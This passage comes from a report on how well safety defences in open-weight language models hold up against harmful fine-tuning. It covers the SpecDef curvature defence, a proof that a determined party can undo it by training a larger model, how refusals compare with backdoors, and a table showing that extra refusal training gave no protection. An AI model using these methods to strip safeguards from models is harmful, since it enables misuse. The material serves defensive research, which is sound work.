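Other defences have also done worse in outside tests than in their developers' own. Hossain and colleagues benchmarked five defended versions of Llama 3, including TAR, and each failed against at least one kind of removal attempt. A review by Casper and colleagues, which they cite, found that developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps in other researchers' tests.

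### How far a developer can slow training down

Rosati and colleagues studied whether a developer could make harmful fine-tuning too slow to be practical. Their analysis starts from a standard result about how many steps training needs. Under simplifying assumptions, the best method that uses only gradients has this guarantee:

steps ≥ √(2L × distance² / ε) − 1

L is the greatest curvature of the training loss, or how sharply the gradient can change as the weights move. The distance is how far the weights are from values that fit the harmful data, and ε is the remaining error that the person training the model will accept. Making L a hundred times larger means about ten times as many steps, and doubling the distance means about twice as many.

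Curvature slows training because it limits the size of a safe step. In a model with only two weights, the loss might curve 100 times as sharply along one as along the other. The steps have to be small enough for the sharp direction, so each may remove only 1 per cent of the error in the flat direction. Halving that error then takes 69 steps. If the sharp direction curves 10,000 times as much as the flat one, each step removes 0.01 per cent and halving the error takes about 6,900 steps.

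SpecDef, the defence that Rosati and colleagues built on this idea, greatly increases the curvature while leaving the model's answers essentially unchanged. It uses no safety data. At its strongest setting, every harmful fine-tuning run on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model wrecked the model's ability to predict text before the run could make it harmful. At weaker settings, the model sometimes learned harmful answers faster than an undefended one.

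The researchers then proved that someone who knows about such a defence can undo it at a limited cost. Suppose M is the largest singular value in the defended weights, a number that SpecDef raises to increase the curvature. By training a model about k times as large, the person can reduce that value to

M^(1/k)

If M is 10,000, doubling the model's size reduces it to 100, and quadrupling the size reduces it to 10. Extra curvature can therefore prevent accidental damage and stop people with little skill or computing power, but it can't guarantee protection against someone capable and determined.

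The proof covers defences that slow training by raising curvature through the weights. It doesn't set the same limit on filtering, which would increase the distance in the formula by leaving the model more to learn. Rosati and colleagues point out that this distance is short for most fine-tuning because a pretrained model is already close to weights that suit the new task. Methods designed to increase the distance after pretraining have not worked well.

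### Could ordinary refusals last in the same way?

A refusal resembles a backdoor in that it appears only after certain inputs, but the inputs that trigger refusals are known to be harmful requests. Harmful fine-tuning therefore corresponds to Canale's test with a known trigger, where a few hundred examples were enough to remove the backdoor at every model size. Fine-tuning on ordinary data, such as mathematics problems, is closer to the test with an unknown trigger because the data contains no harmful requests. This fits the evidence that safety training holds up better against ordinary data than against harmful data.

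The comparison with backdoors isn't exact, because ordinary data can still weaken refusals, as chemistry examples did in the study by Minder and colleagues. A model can open its response with a refusal or a normal answer, and ordinary training makes the normal opening more likely. A backdoor with an unusual trigger may have no such competing response.

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold answers that it may still know, so adding more refusal examples can't provide the protection that comes from missing knowledge. The Llama model that stopped refusing when it had to reply with a single letter could still answer questions about hazardous biology correctly.

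Training a model on more refusals might still slow harmful fine-tuning down. *Representation Noising* tests this directly, as a comparison for its own method. The researchers took Meta's smallest Llama 2 chat model, trained one copy to refuse 10,000 more harmful questions, and then fine-tuned both that copy and the original on harmful answers. The table shows average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, at the lowest and highest of three learning rates.

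| Harmful fine-tuning | Ordinary chat model | With 10,000 more refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 examples, lowest rate | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 examples, lowest rate | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 examples, highest rate | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 examples, highest rate | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The extra refusals gave no protection. In the mildest test, the copy trained on more refusals ended up far more harmful, and Ji and colleagues found much the same when they trained models on more safe answers. Both studies took their safe and harmful examples from BeaverTails, so the problem may be specific to safety data that closely resembles the later harmful data. The result also comes from a single model that had already been through Meta's safety training, and most of the tests used enough harmful training to push both copies to about the same score. Tests with 10 or 50 harmful examples might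 have shown a delay that the larger ones would hide.
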